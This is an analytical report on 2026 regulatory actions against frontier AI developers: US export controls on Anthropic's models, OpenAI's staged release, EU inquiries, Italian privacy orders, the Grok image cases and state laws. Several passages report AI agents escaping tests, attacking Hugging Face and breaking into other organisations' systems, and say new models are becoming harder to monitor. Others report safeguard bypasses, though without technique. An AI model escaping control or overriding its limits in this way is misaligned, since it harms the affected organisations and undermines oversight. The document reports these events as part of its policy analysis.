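In his order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told agencies to design the voluntary framework for early access. A developer could also use the framework to ask whether a model still in development counted as a covered frontier model.

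The government's 30 days of access come before the release to "trusted partners", not the public release. A developer that handed over a model on 1 March and used the full period would give it to partners on 31 March, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners could have it before the public does. Some industry officials had wanted to cut the government's access to 14 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

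Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework, so both June interventions happened before the companies had a process to follow.

The order does not authorise any licensing requirement, but a later clause preserves any authority a department already has by law. The Commerce Department could therefore require Anthropic to get an export licence without contradicting the order. The order also gives companies no right to sue the government for ignoring it.

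### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing software flaws.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

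On 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. In a letter that arrived just after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for all customers.

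#### Whether Anthropic refused to act

The government says it imposed export controls because Anthropic would not act. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, David Sacks wrote that officials asked Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or pull the model and that he refused. A senior official quoted by IAPP called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

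A source close to Anthropic gave a different account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The source said that the first call included no details of the flaw, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was easy to reach. An official said the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat. The source denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

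Both accounts of the refusal may be largely true. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic's denial is about fixing the flaw, not withdrawing the model. A company that won't recall a product within 90 minutes may still be willing to repair it, but officials who think the product is dangerous will want it off the market until it is fixed.

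#### How serious the bypass was

Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to reach the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and the results unremarkable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company repeated the work in Amazon's report with other models, and that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, which every model Anthropic tested could reproduce.

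Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could check it. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That would be awkward for the department, but the description comes from Anthropic.

Even if Anthropic is right about the results, officials had some reason to worry more about Fable 5 than about GPT-5.5. The model behind Fable 5's safeguards could attack software better than all but the most skilled human experts, so a small gap in those safeguards could do more harm than a similar gap in GPT-5.5's. Officials also could not be sure on 12 June that a small gap would stay small.

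#### The concern about Chinese access

A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was not available to the public. Officials may have been worried about the organisations that had access to it.

According to a Washington Post report summarised by Herrera and Nolan, the government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was nevertheless pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about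 Chinese access* also connects the order to suspicions that a Chinese organisation had used Mythos.

If these reports are right, the government had a reason to restrict Anthropic that did not apply to OpenAI, and Amazon's discovery only prompted it to act. This would also explain the hurry. Because the letter gave no details, Anthropic spent the following days defending Fable 5's safeguards, although officials may have been at least as worried about Mythos 5's customers.

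Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, testified to Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026) but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. The letter went out one day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, so the evaluation was either very quick or already under way. An evaluation already under way would support Kessler's account and fit the report about the National Security Agency.

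### Why export law plausibly allowed the order

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers that the June letter relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department send an "is-informed" letter, the private notice that Anthropic received, if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

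The government has a reasonable argument under both. A model that can find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them would be useful to a foreign intelligence service, and Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepts that public evidence of the models' abilities gives that concern a factual basis. Export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, which explains why the order covered foreign nationals living there. The department could also argue that an order limited to China and Russia would have been easy to evade, since Anthropic could not tell who its users were.

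The argument depends on treating the use of a model over the internet as an export. If an employee in Canada asks Fable 5 a question, the employee receives an answer, but the model stays on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using cloud software remotely in this way was not an export. Congress has been considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought existing law did not cover it.

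The order also applied to every foreign national in the world, although the regulation behind it concerns particular countries. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. The legal basis was plausible enough that Anthropic would have taken a serious risk by disobeying, but the government might well have lost in court.

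### How Anthropic got its models back

The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter restored access to Mythos 5 for selected partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Bove reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access. Fable 5 stayed offline. Officials restored Mythos 5 first even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, presumably because they knew who would be using it.

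On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests to the main model. The company says the classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

DW cites a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick said he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, among other things. Anthropic's own list has four commitments:

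- It will give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with staff to help the testers.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant ways around the safeguards and share the repairs for testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

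Anthropic says these commitments partly continue work it was already doing. They are formally voluntary, since Anthropic faces no stated penalty for breaking them, but it made them while the government was keeping the company's best model off the market. The Commerce Department could presumably issue a new order if a new risk appeared, because Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, says the decision to lift the restrictions reflects the risks "now presented" by the models.

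### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that they did so because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut down its models (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Sam Altman also discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick on 24 June, two days before the launch.

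OpenAI released the model on 26 June to a small group of partners. Bloomberg put the number at 20, according to The Stack. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent the government the names of customers and received feedback. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and said it should not become the "long-term default".

CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman says OpenAI made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the government. He did not say what the changes were, so it is hard to tell whether the delay made the model safer.

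Altman's account suggests a cooperative process, but a week after the release, Kessler made the pressure behind such requests explicit. When asked how to get the next company to come forward voluntarily, he told Congress that developers now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path set out in the June order.

### Google, Microsoft, xAI and Meta

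Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to CAISI's tests in May, and no export order or request to limit a release is publicly known for any of them. Reports about Meta seem to conflict. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* said in May that every major American frontier developer was taking part in the government's reviews. Seven weeks later, Quartz (2026) cited a New York Times report that Meta was the only major developer without an agreement and that officials were pressing it to sign one.

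The June report is right that Meta had not yet signed. Tom's Hardware reached its conclusion by counting five major developers and leaving Meta out. On 24 June, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company was still "working through the details" and hoped to sign soon. Fortune (2026) later reported that Meta and other companies at a White House meeting on 4 August had agreed to a new voluntary review framework. Early August is therefore the earliest date by which Meta is known to have accepted government reviews of any kind. It may have signed a separate agreement with CAISI before or after the meeting.

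Meta and xAI, which was by then part of SpaceX, each released an updated model in the same week as GPT-5.6. Axios mentions no federal limits on either launch and describes both companies as trying to catch up with the leaders. The government had a good reason not to restrict their models if they were much weaker at hacking than the leaders' models. But if Meta's model was comparable, Meta was able to release it freely despite not having signed an agreement that its rivals had signed.

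It is difficult for outsiders to compare how the government handled later releases, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 and newer versions of xAI's Grok. The government did not plan to publish the August framework, and "is-informed" letters are private. The public learned of the GPT-5.6 request because somebody leaked it the day before the launch. When a company releases a model without news of government involvement, officials may have asked for nothing, or the company may have quietly agreed to a request.

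### The cases side by side

| | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Amazon's report of a bypass, three days or less after release; reported concern about Chinese access | Preview of the model's hacking abilities before release | No CAISI agreement, unlike its main rivals |
| Legal form | Export control order with criminal and civil penalties | Request | Request to sign a voluntary agreement |
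| Notice | About 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account | At least two weeks of talks before launch | Not applicable; no release restricted |
| Length | 18 days; partial relief after 14 | 13 days | Still unsigned on 24 June; joined the wider framework on 4 August |
| Reasons given | None specific in the letter; officials later cited the bypass and Anthropic's response | Security concerns about a model of this ability | National security testing |
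| Outcome | Offline for all customers, then restored after a repair and four commitments | About 20 partners at first, then general release after more tests | No publicly known limit on its models |

### Whether the government treated the companies unevenly

The government treated Anthropic much more harshly than OpenAI. Anthropic lost a product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, while OpenAI had to wait less than two weeks to launch a new one. This treatment was unfair only if the companies posed similar risks and behaved similarly, and the government had no legitimate reason for the difference.

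The models were close in capability. Axios's source put GPT-5.6 in the same class as Mythos, and Roytburg and Nolan describe it as slightly behind Mythos 5. Such a small difference could not justify treating them so differently. Their similarity may even suggest that the government was fairly consistent, because two weeks after restricting one company's most capable models, it asked that company's closest rival to restrict its own.

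Timing explains more of the difference in how the government treated the two companies. GPT-5.6 was not yet on the market, so officials could ask OpenAI to wait. Fable 5 was already in public use when officials learned about the bypass, and any remedy that worked quickly had to take something away from customers. The government might have been just as strict with OpenAI if somebody had found a bypass in GPT-5.6 three days after its release.

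The government could have raised its concerns about Fable 5 earlier. Anthropic says it worked with US officials, among others, to test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. A source told Herrera and Nolan that the government had not told Anthropic before 12 June that it considered exporting Fable 5 a national security threat. Fox Business's sources say officials did warn Anthropic that the launch would be the first test case for the executive order. Even if Anthropic got that warning, it had no rules to follow, because agencies had not yet designed the framework.

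Cooperation is a weak reason for treating the two companies differently, because the government asked them for different things. OpenAI had weeks to discuss a staged launch, while Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw a public product over a flaw it thought was minor. Anthropic's expansion of the list of organisations with access to Mythos is a stronger reason, since a company that gives a dangerous model to organisations the government has not approved may deserve stricter treatment. However, the approval process was informal, and no published rule required Anthropic to ask before adding names.

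Politics could also have affected the decision. Officials had been fighting Anthropic over its Pentagon contract for months, and the company was suing them. Altman sat next to Trump at the G7 summit in June while Amodei sat across the room. This history may well have made officials quicker to see bad faith in Anthropic's response. But the government also restricted OpenAI's model within ten days of the summit and gave Anthropic its models back before GPT-5.6 went on general release, which would be odd if the aim was to hurt Anthropic and help OpenAI. Sacks, usually one of Anthropic's fiercest critics, said during the shutdown that the problem "should be easily resolved".

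Events later in the summer also count against simple favouritism. By early August, both companies had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. The government invited both to discuss voluntary testing, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). It is not publicly known to have issued an export order against either company over those incidents.

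The most troubling comparison for the government is GPT-5.5, which remained on sale throughout the shutdown even though Anthropic said the model could produce the results that had alarmed officials. If those results were the real reason for the order, the government should have restricted GPT-5.5 too, or at least explained why it did not. The comparison is much weaker if officials were instead worried about what else Fable 5 might do, or about who was using Mythos 5.

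Based on the public evidence, the government had defensible reasons to briefly restrict both companies' models. It has not given a good reason for restricting Anthropic's with so little notice and no written explanation. It may have acted out of hostility, or it may have been improvising its first order of this kind and then handled the second case better.

### The records that would settle it

On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for much of the missing evidence in a letter to Lutnick containing 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Most usefully, they asked whether the department had tested all models against the same standard, and requested the results. The different treatment was justified if CAISI's files show that Fable 5 was much easier to misuse than GPT-5.5, or much more dangerous once someone got past its safeguards. The government would have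 a hard time defending it if the files show no real difference or contain no tests of GPT-5.5.

Records dated before 12 June would also help. A May assessment that recommended controls because of the Mythos customer list would support officials' account that they acted on security grounds. Notes of the 12 June calls would show whether Amodei refused to fix the flaw or only to withdraw the model, and what officials had told him about the flaw by then. OpenAI's correspondence with the White House would show whether the company could really have refused the request, and which customers the government turned down.

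The members of Congress also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they say the 2018 act requires for controls on emerging technologies. Kessler partly answered this in his July testimony. He said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, because "is-informed" letters do not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That may be true under the regulation on military intelligence, but the June letter also relied on the act itself.

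Officials' private messages about Anthropic would be the best evidence of their motives, as they were in the Pentagon case. The Pentagon messages became public only because Anthropic sued. In this case, Anthropic complied and negotiated instead, which got its models back in less than three weeks but left the government with little need to explain its actions.

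## Enforcement by European and US state regulators

Several European and state regulators have acted against more than one AI developer, so outsiders can compare how each regulator treats similar conduct. The outcomes have often differed, and many of the differences have ordinary explanations, such as where a company has its European headquarters or whether its product posts images in public. Too little is public about the EU's newest cases to judge them yet.

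### What signing the EU Code changes

One way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act is to follow the Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk".

Under its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) mainly checks whether a company that has signed the Code is following it, and may count compliance in the company's favour when setting a fine. A developer that doesn't sign has to report its own measures and explain why they are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because officials know less about how the developer works.

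Companies that sign the Code can still face enforcement. Under the guidelines, only companies that follow formal technical standards, which are meant to replace the Code eventually, get a legal presumption of compliance. Signing can also make a breach easier to prove. If the Code calls for an outside test and two companies skip it, the signatory has plainly departed from the Code, while the other company can still argue that its internal test was just as good.

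Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). xAI signed only the safety chapter. Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code* reports that the company called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. xAI therefore has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

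Closer scrutiny of Meta would not in itself be unfair, because any developer can sign the code, the Commission announced the consequences of not signing in advance, and officials need more information from a company that uses its own methods to comply. There is no public evidence that officials have used the extra requests to punish Meta for Kaplan's criticism.

In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission also promised signatories leniency until August 2026, saying it would assume good faith if they had not yet carried out all their commitments. According to the same document, release dates make a larger difference, because developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. A model released in July 2025 therefore has two years to comply, while an equally capable one released that September had to comply at once.

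### What the AI Office has done since August

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, order changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Informal talks remain its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

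The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which must be wrong, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

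One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks. That is a good way to choose targets because both criteria concern a company's conduct. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, so the office was not pursuing only American firms.

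The office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's escapes, as Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed in October. The requests covered the attack on Hugging Face and the three organisations that Anthropic's models had broken into. The office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

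In a further request in November, it asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

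Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect the Commission to open formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined either company.

#### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them once a model got out and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

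The Commission has a reasonable argument, because Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks that arise from developing them, as well as from selling them. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains. But the Act exempts some research, and its duties fall on companies that put a model on the EU market, so the argument is weaker for a model that a company never released there. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so a judge may have to decide.

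#### Whether the office singled out two companies

In a speech to the Act's scientific panel on 9 October, Virkkunen also mentioned losses of control at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, Punto Informatico reports. She has confirmed requests about the incidents only to OpenAI and Anthropic.

This is the closest thing to a matched comparison under the AI Act. The Commission knew about the incidents at all four companies, so ignorance cannot explain a difference in treatment. But it does not publish a list of the companies that receive its requests, so Google and Meta may have received the same questions. If they did not, their incidents may have been much less serious than an attack by hundreds of agents. It would still be odd if Meta received no request, since the guidelines suggest that a company outside the Code should expect more questions than one inside it.

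The office seems to have treated OpenAI and Anthropic similarly. It sent both companies requests about their incidents, even though OpenAI had been more helpful earlier. In the spring, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model for cybersecurity, while Anthropic had made no such offer after four or five meetings about Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

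The two companies do not clearly differ in how they reported the incidents either. Commission officials said both had told them about the incidents before going public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). However, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's attack from a company blog post. The officials were in a better position to know, but the dates of the companies' notices would settle which account is right.

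Both outcomes carry a political risk. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, so formal cases against two of them will invite the charge of bias. Campaigners who want strict enforcement worry instead about the precedent. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI as saying that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wants the office to focus on the few developers with the most capable models, most of which are American. That priority would be defensible even if all of those developers came from one country.

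### What the 2026 amendments delayed

The EU amended the Act in July, days before the new powers began. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to 2 December 2027. Makers of regulated products, such as medical devices, that contain high-risk AI have until 2 August 2028. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes both delays.

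The amendments did not postpone the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. This made coverage unequal, since a company that sells recruitment software got more time while the developer of the model inside that software did not. The Commission said it proposed the delay because technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready, and frontier developers already had the Code to follow.

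### Italy's actions against three chatbots

Well before the AI Act applied, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), against OpenAI, Luka (the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika) and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| | Replika | ChatGPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concerns | Risks to children and vulnerable people; no effective age check | No legal basis for using personal data in training; poor notice to users; no age check | Inadequate answers about what data it collected and where it stored them |
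| First order | February 2023 | March 2023, ten days after a data leak | January 2025, two days after the Garante sent questions |
| Immediate remedy | Halt to processing Italian users' data | The same; service returned in about four weeks | The same |
| Later penalty | €5 million in 2025 | €15 million in December 2024; a Rome court annulled it in March 2026 | None known |

The Garante was fast in all three cases. It let ChatGPT return after OpenAI added an age check, explained its use of data more clearly and gave people a way to object to it. DeepSeek's companies, by contrast, told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. A regulator can hardly negotiate improvements with a company that denies its authority, which largely explains why DeepSeek got only two days.

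The Garante imposed the largest of these fines on OpenAI, but the court annulled the ChatGPT decision, so OpenAI owed nothing while the smaller company behind Replika still had a €5 million penalty.

#### Rivals with similar practices

The complaint about training data could have applied to almost any developer of large language models in 2023, because they all trained on internet text that contained personal information. Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on an OpenAI model and was available in Italy when the Garante stopped ChatGPT. No similar order against Microsoft is publicly known.

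The most likely explanation is jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in the EU deals mostly with the privacy regulator of that country. For Microsoft, Google, Meta and X, this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. OpenAI had no main office in the EU in early 2023, and Luka and DeepSeek had none either, so Italy's regulator, the Garante, could act against all three directly. OpenAI has since made Ireland its European base, and the Garante has passed its file on OpenAI to the Irish regulator.

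Ireland did act against some of the rivals, but neither Meta nor X had to take a chatbot offline. In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts at the Irish regulator's request. That August, the regulator went to court over X's use of posts to train Grok, xAI's chatbot, and X agreed to stop using some of the data.

A person in Milan could therefore have had the same complaint about two chatbots and seen only one shut down. Italy could have used an emergency procedure that lets a national regulator act for up to three months against a company based in another member state. But the data leak gave it a specific reason to start with ChatGPT, which was also by far the best-known product. The companies were treated unevenly, mostly because of how the GDPR divides responsibility.

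### The sexualised images made with Grok

Around New Year 2026, users of X discovered they could ask Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of women, and some of children, and posted them as public replies. X first limited the feature to paying subscribers and then, in mid-January, said it had blocked Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

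Regulators responded within weeks, under different laws:

| Authority | First formal step in January 2026 | What it was examining |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Investigation opened on 12 January | Whether X had protected UK users from illegal content |
| California's attorney general | Investigation announced on 14 January; demand to stop two days later | The creation and spread of the images |
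| European Commission | Formal investigation later in the month | Whether X had assessed and reduced the risks from Grok |
| 35 attorneys general | Joint letter to xAI on 23 January | What the company would do to prevent and remove the images |

The Commission used the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, because the AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers. Ofcom also investigated X as a platform, under the UK's Online Safety Act. It said it could not investigate images that people created in the separate Grok app because of gaps in the law's coverage of chatbots. California could pursue Grok's maker more directly.

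Elon Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship. The agencies' speed does little to support his complaint, since child abuse material is illegal almost everywhere and regulators normally respond to it urgently. Comparing how the agencies treated similar tools would test the complaint better.

Wired reported in December 2025 that users were getting Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to alter ordinary photographs of women to show them in bikinis. No formal investigation of Google or OpenAI on the scale of the Grok cases is publicly known. Regulators appear to have treated tools with similar abilities differently, but the tools also differed in ways that affect how much harm they do and how easily a regulator can find it. Grok published its images on a social network with hundreds of millions of users, often in reply to the woman in the photograph. Google and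 OpenAI prohibited such images, and people who got round their safeguards usually had to post the results themselves.

Before the xAI investigations, regulators had pursued much smaller companies over similar images. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "nudify" websites in 2024, and Ofcom fined the company behind one such site £50,000 in November 2025 for failing to check users' ages. xAI was the first frontier developer to face so many investigations at once over sexualised images.

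The EU has since reduced its dependence on platform law by banning AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit images or child abuse material. The ban was part of the July amendments and took effect on 2 December 2026. If another developer's image tool now produces what Grok produced, regulators can act even if no social network is involved. Their response to such a case would be a fairer comparison with the Grok cases than anything that happened in January.

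### Colorado and the effort to displace state laws

In the United States, a developer's duties also depend on which states it serves. While California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI, Colorado's 2024 AI law required developers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, including those about jobs, housing and loans.

Under Colorado's law, an employer in Denver that used an AI model to rank job applicants would have had duties that employers in states without such a law did not. The companies that developed the ranking system would also have had duties. A company that sells nationwide would have had to run two systems or follow Colorado's rules everywhere.

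xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, before the law took effect. It argued that the state was violating the First Amendment by forcing developers to change what their models say to suit the state's views on discrimination. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. In May, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one, due to take effect in January 2027, that relies more on telling people when AI plays a part in a decision. The suit may have hastened the change, although Colorado's governor and legislature had been trying to rewrite the law since 2024 and had already delayed it once.

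xAI's rivals also escaped the original duties, without paying for the lawsuit or publicly opposing a law against discrimination. The case is therefore a poor example of favouritism towards Musk's company, even with federal support.

The Trump administration has tried to remove such differences between states more generally. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome and to use some broadband funding as leverage against the states that had them.

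An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still have to comply with state laws unless Congress or a court intervenes. The order also lets federal officials choose which state laws to challenge. If the task force sues one state over a law but leaves a similar law elsewhere alone, it will have treated the two states and the companies in them differently. A federal statute would be more even, but if it replaced state duties with weaker ones, it would make companies equal mainly by requiring less of them.

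### What a proper comparison would need

Complaints influence which companies regulators investigate, and who can complain depends on the law. The AI Act's public complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Businesses that build on a model can complain about its developer through a separate channel, and people who work with the developer can report it anonymously. A developer with many business customers is therefore more likely to face a complaint than one that uses its best model internally.

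A regulator opening more investigations into one company than another is not by itself evidence of bias. In a hypothetical example, a regulator opens ten investigations into company A, which has 50 million users and attracted 100 complaints, and one into company B, which has 5 million users and attracted ten. Both companies attracted two complaints per million users, and the regulator investigated one in ten complaints about each.

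Small agencies also cannot pursue every case. Earlier this year the AI Office had more than 140 staff, of whom just over 40 worked in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). National regulators are further behind. By March only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact under the Act, 高 reports. A company may escape action because its country's regulator has not yet started work.

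The largest gap in the evidence is decisions to take no action, which agencies rarely publish. If a regulator examined Google's incident for a month, found no breach and published nothing, outsiders could not tell whether it had investigated at all.

A proper study would start with incidents, including those that led to no case. For each one, researchers would need to know:

- what happened, how many people it affected and whether the company had done it before;
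- when the regulator learned of it, and whether from the company, a complaint or the press;
- which law applied on that date, and which authority had power over the company;
- how the company responded, including whether it fixed the problem or withheld information;
- every step the regulator took, with dates, and its reasons for stopping;
- the final remedy after any appeal.

Researchers could then have specialists rate the severity of each incident without seeing the company's name, and compare pairs with similar ratings under the same regulator. There are too few frontier developers for subtle statistical analysis, so the study would depend on a few closely matched pairs. The four companies in Virkkunen's speech would be a good place to start. The AI Office could make that possible without revealing trade secrets by publishing which of them it questioned, when, and about which duties,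 and why it closed any case without action.

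## Who is covered by the rules, and what that does to competition

Legislators have decided which frontier AI companies have legal duties mostly by the amount of computation used to train a model and, in the United States, the developer's revenue. Rivals on opposite sides of these thresholds have different costs, even if officials treat them fairly. The effect on competition is hard to estimate because the AI laws are new and most existing measurements are of the effects of privacy law.

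### The thresholds in Europe, California and New York

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Its developer must then meet the safety duties for models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the developer argue that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception, and the Commission, acting through its AI Office, decides whether to agree.

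The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) include the number of parameters, the training data and the amount of computation. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, a developer can ask the Commission to reassess a designation, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

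California's SB 53 sets fixed thresholds for training compute and revenue. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a company cannot avoid the revenue threshold by training its models in a subsidiary that has no revenue.

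A frontier developer below the revenue line has only light duties. It must report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. But the law's civil penalty applies only to large developers, as METR notes, so a smaller developer can't be fined under the law for breaching these duties.

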